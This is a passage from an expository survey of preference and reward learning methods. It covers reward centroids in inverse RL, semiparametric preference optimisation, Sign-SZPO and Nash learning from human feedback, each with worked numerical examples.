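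A second experiment avoids that problem. Five demonstrators each knew how to use one of five arithmetic tools, and a 1.5-billion-parameter language model learned to score their answers. The model scored a correct answer above one with at most one wrong tool call 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% of the time with five. Maximum-entropy IRL averaged 32%, below the 50% that a constant reward would get.

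### Averaging over the set

Another way to choose a reward is to average over the feasible set. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, study this approach for using an expert's reward in a new environment. A simple average over all rewards between −1 and 1 favours some policies over others before any data are observed. They limit the values and advantages of optimal behaviour instead of the rewards, which removes that bias in the original environment and gives simple formulas for the average.

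If the expert is optimal, the average reward, after rescaling, is 1 for the action she takes in each state she visits and 0 for the other actions in that state. If she follows the maximum-entropy version of softmax, the average reward is $\log\pi(a\mid s)$, the logarithm of her probability of taking action $a$ in state $s$.

These formulas still depend on a choice model. For the expert who picks A 75% of the time, the softmax formula gives rewards of −0.29 and −1.39. The difference is $\log3\approx1.10$, the same as with the MLE. Both methods also give a reward of minus infinity to an action she never takes. Lazzati and Metelli assume a known minimum probability for every action and replace any lower estimated probability with it. The amount of data needed for a given accuracy is inversely proportional to that minimum.

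In their simulations, a learner used the average reward in a grid where the arrow actions moved it in the opposite direction. It mostly tried to repeat the expert's actions in the states she had visited. That makes sense if the expert cared about the actions themselves, but not if she was using them to reach a destination.

### Learning the link from the data

Feasible sets don't account for how often an annotator prefers one option to another. A less drastic approach still assumes that preferences depend on reward differences, but not that the link between the two is logistic. *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) does this for training language models, allowing the link to be any non-decreasing curve that is the same for every pair.

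Suppose annotators prefer A to B 60% of the time, B to C 60% and A to C 80%. BTL can't match these figures, because the first two rates would imply 69% for the last pair. If the link function is unknown, the first two rates imply equal reward gaps, and the third shows that the function reaches 80% at twice that gap.

But three responses are rarely enough. If the first two rates were 60% and 70%, the second gap would be larger, but the data wouldn't show by how much. Kallus therefore needs an identification condition, under which any two rewards that explain the preferences equally well lead to the same policy. It holds if the responses are varied enough for their gaps to add up in many different combinations. The condition wouldn't help with a greedy evaluator, who gives the same answers whether the middle of three options is worth 0.9 or 0.1.

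Even then, the overall scale of the rewards remains unknown, because stretching the rewards and the curve together leaves the choice probabilities unchanged. Kallus therefore sets a limit on the policy's KL divergence from the reference policy, instead of fixing the weight $\beta$ of the KL penalty. In the earlier example of a rare and a common response, a KL limit of about 1.04 raises the rare response's probability from 1% to 37%, whether annotators prefer it 60% or 99% of the time. The strength of a preference matters only relative to preferences on other responses and prompts.

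There are three versions of the method, all of which use the policy's shift from one response towards the other as the implied reward difference, as DPO does:

- Profiled optimisation alternates between fitting the best non-decreasing curve and updating the policy. It converges to the right policy under the stated conditions, but with no guaranteed speed.
- Orthogonalised optimisation estimates the preference rate at each implied reward difference by smoothing over nearby comparisons. Small errors in this estimate have little effect on the policy.
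- Ranking optimisation compares pairs with other pairs. A pair whose first response won should have a larger implied difference than one whose first response lost.

The second and third versions have guaranteed convergence rates, but only if the link's slope stays above some positive constant. For one moderately complex class of policies, the second version's error bound shrinks like $n^{-1/4}$ and the third's like $n^{-1/12}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving the bound then takes 16 times as much data for the second version and about 4,000 times as much for the third. All the guarantees assume that the policy class contains the best permitted policy and that training finds the true optimum. In practice, the ranking version uses a logistic loss, which its theorem doesn't cover.

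Kallus tested the methods on synthetic preferences with a link made from two shifted logistic curves. At the largest shift, the option with the higher reward is preferred 56% of the time when the reward difference is 1, and 94% of the time when it is 2. With 1,000 comparisons and no shift, all the methods did well. As the shift grew, DPO and the ranking version got worse. The profiled version changed little but performed less well overall. The orthogonalised version did best throughout.

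A second test trained a 600-million-parameter language model on simulated labels for 5,000 prompts. DPO again got worse as the link became less logistic, and the new methods held up better. The ranking version was the most stable, while the other two were noisy. Kallus treats this result as qualitative because the test had only four repetitions. Neither test used human labels. No common link could fit the example with A, B and C.

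### Asking only which policy is better

Zhang and Ying (2025), in *Sign-SZPO*, avoid estimating the link. Their algorithm makes a small random change to the policy's parameters, samples behaviour from the old and new versions, and asks annotators which they prefer. It moves the parameters in the direction of the change if most answers favour the new version, and in the opposite direction otherwise. The update depends only on which policy has the higher average reward, and the majority answer identifies that policy under any increasing, symmetric link once annotators see enough behaviour from each.

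An annotator who sees too few trajectories can favor the policy with the lower average reward. Suppose one policy always earns 0.5 and another earns 1 with probability 40% and 0.3 otherwise, averaging 0.58. An annotator who almost always picks the higher reward chooses the first policy 60% of the time when comparing single trajectories. If she compares the average rewards of batches of 25 trajectories, she chooses the second about 85% of the time. Zhang and Ying acknowledge that people may not average large batches accurately.

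The algorithm provably approaches a stationary point, where small changes to the parameters no longer improve the policy, but this may not be the best policy. The proof also assumes that the policy's average reward varies smoothly with its parameters and that the link function is smooth with a positive slope at zero, which excludes a greedy evaluator.

The approach needs a lot of new data. Halving the error bound takes 4 times as many updates, 16 times as many questions per update and batches 16 times as large. In total, that is 64 times as many answers and about 1,000 times as many trajectories. The bound also grows with the square root of the number of parameters, which is about 32,000 for a model with a billion parameters. Existing comparisons can't be used, because each question is about the current policy. Zhang and Ying report that the method was robust in experiments where the assumed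 link was wrong.

### Dropping the reward

All the methods above keep a reward function, so none of them can represent preferences that form a cycle. Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues introduced in 2024, replaces the reward with a model of how often each response beats each other response. If $p(y\succ y')$ is that rate, one policy beats another with probability

$$\mathcal{P}(\pi\succ\pi')=\sum_{y,y'}\pi(y)\,\pi'(y')\,p(y\succ y').$$

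It looks for a policy that no other permitted policy beats more than half the time. Such a policy always exists if any mixture of responses is allowed, because comparing two policies is a symmetric two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss.

In the example with A, B and C, the Nash solution is to always give A, which beats each of the others 51% of the time. BTL ranked B first, and its ranking changed with how often each pair was compared. The Nash solution depends only on the preference rates, so uneven sampling affects how accurately one can estimate those rates but not which answer is correct.

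When preferences form a cycle, the solution is a lottery. In the earlier sycophancy example, where responses a and b agree with a user's false belief and c and d correct it, the Nash policy gives b 42% of the time, c 45%, d 13% and a never. No other policy beats it more than half the time, but two users who ask the same question may get opposite answers.

The method assumes that preference rates are stable and that winning a majority is the right goal. It also has more to estimate, since for 100 responses BTL has 99 reward differences, while a general preference model has 4,950 separate rates. A neural network can share information between pairs, but errors on rarely compared pairs still matter, as they do under BTL. Huang and colleagues proved that data covering a single good policy are not enough for a guarantee in this setting, because the policy also has to do well against other policies.

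Training is harder too, because the policy has to improve against an opponent that changes with it. It also doesn't produce a reward that anyone could use in another environment or weigh against a downside. In the divided population described earlier, where B was worth 1.48 to people on average and A only 1.02, the Nash policy would still always give A.
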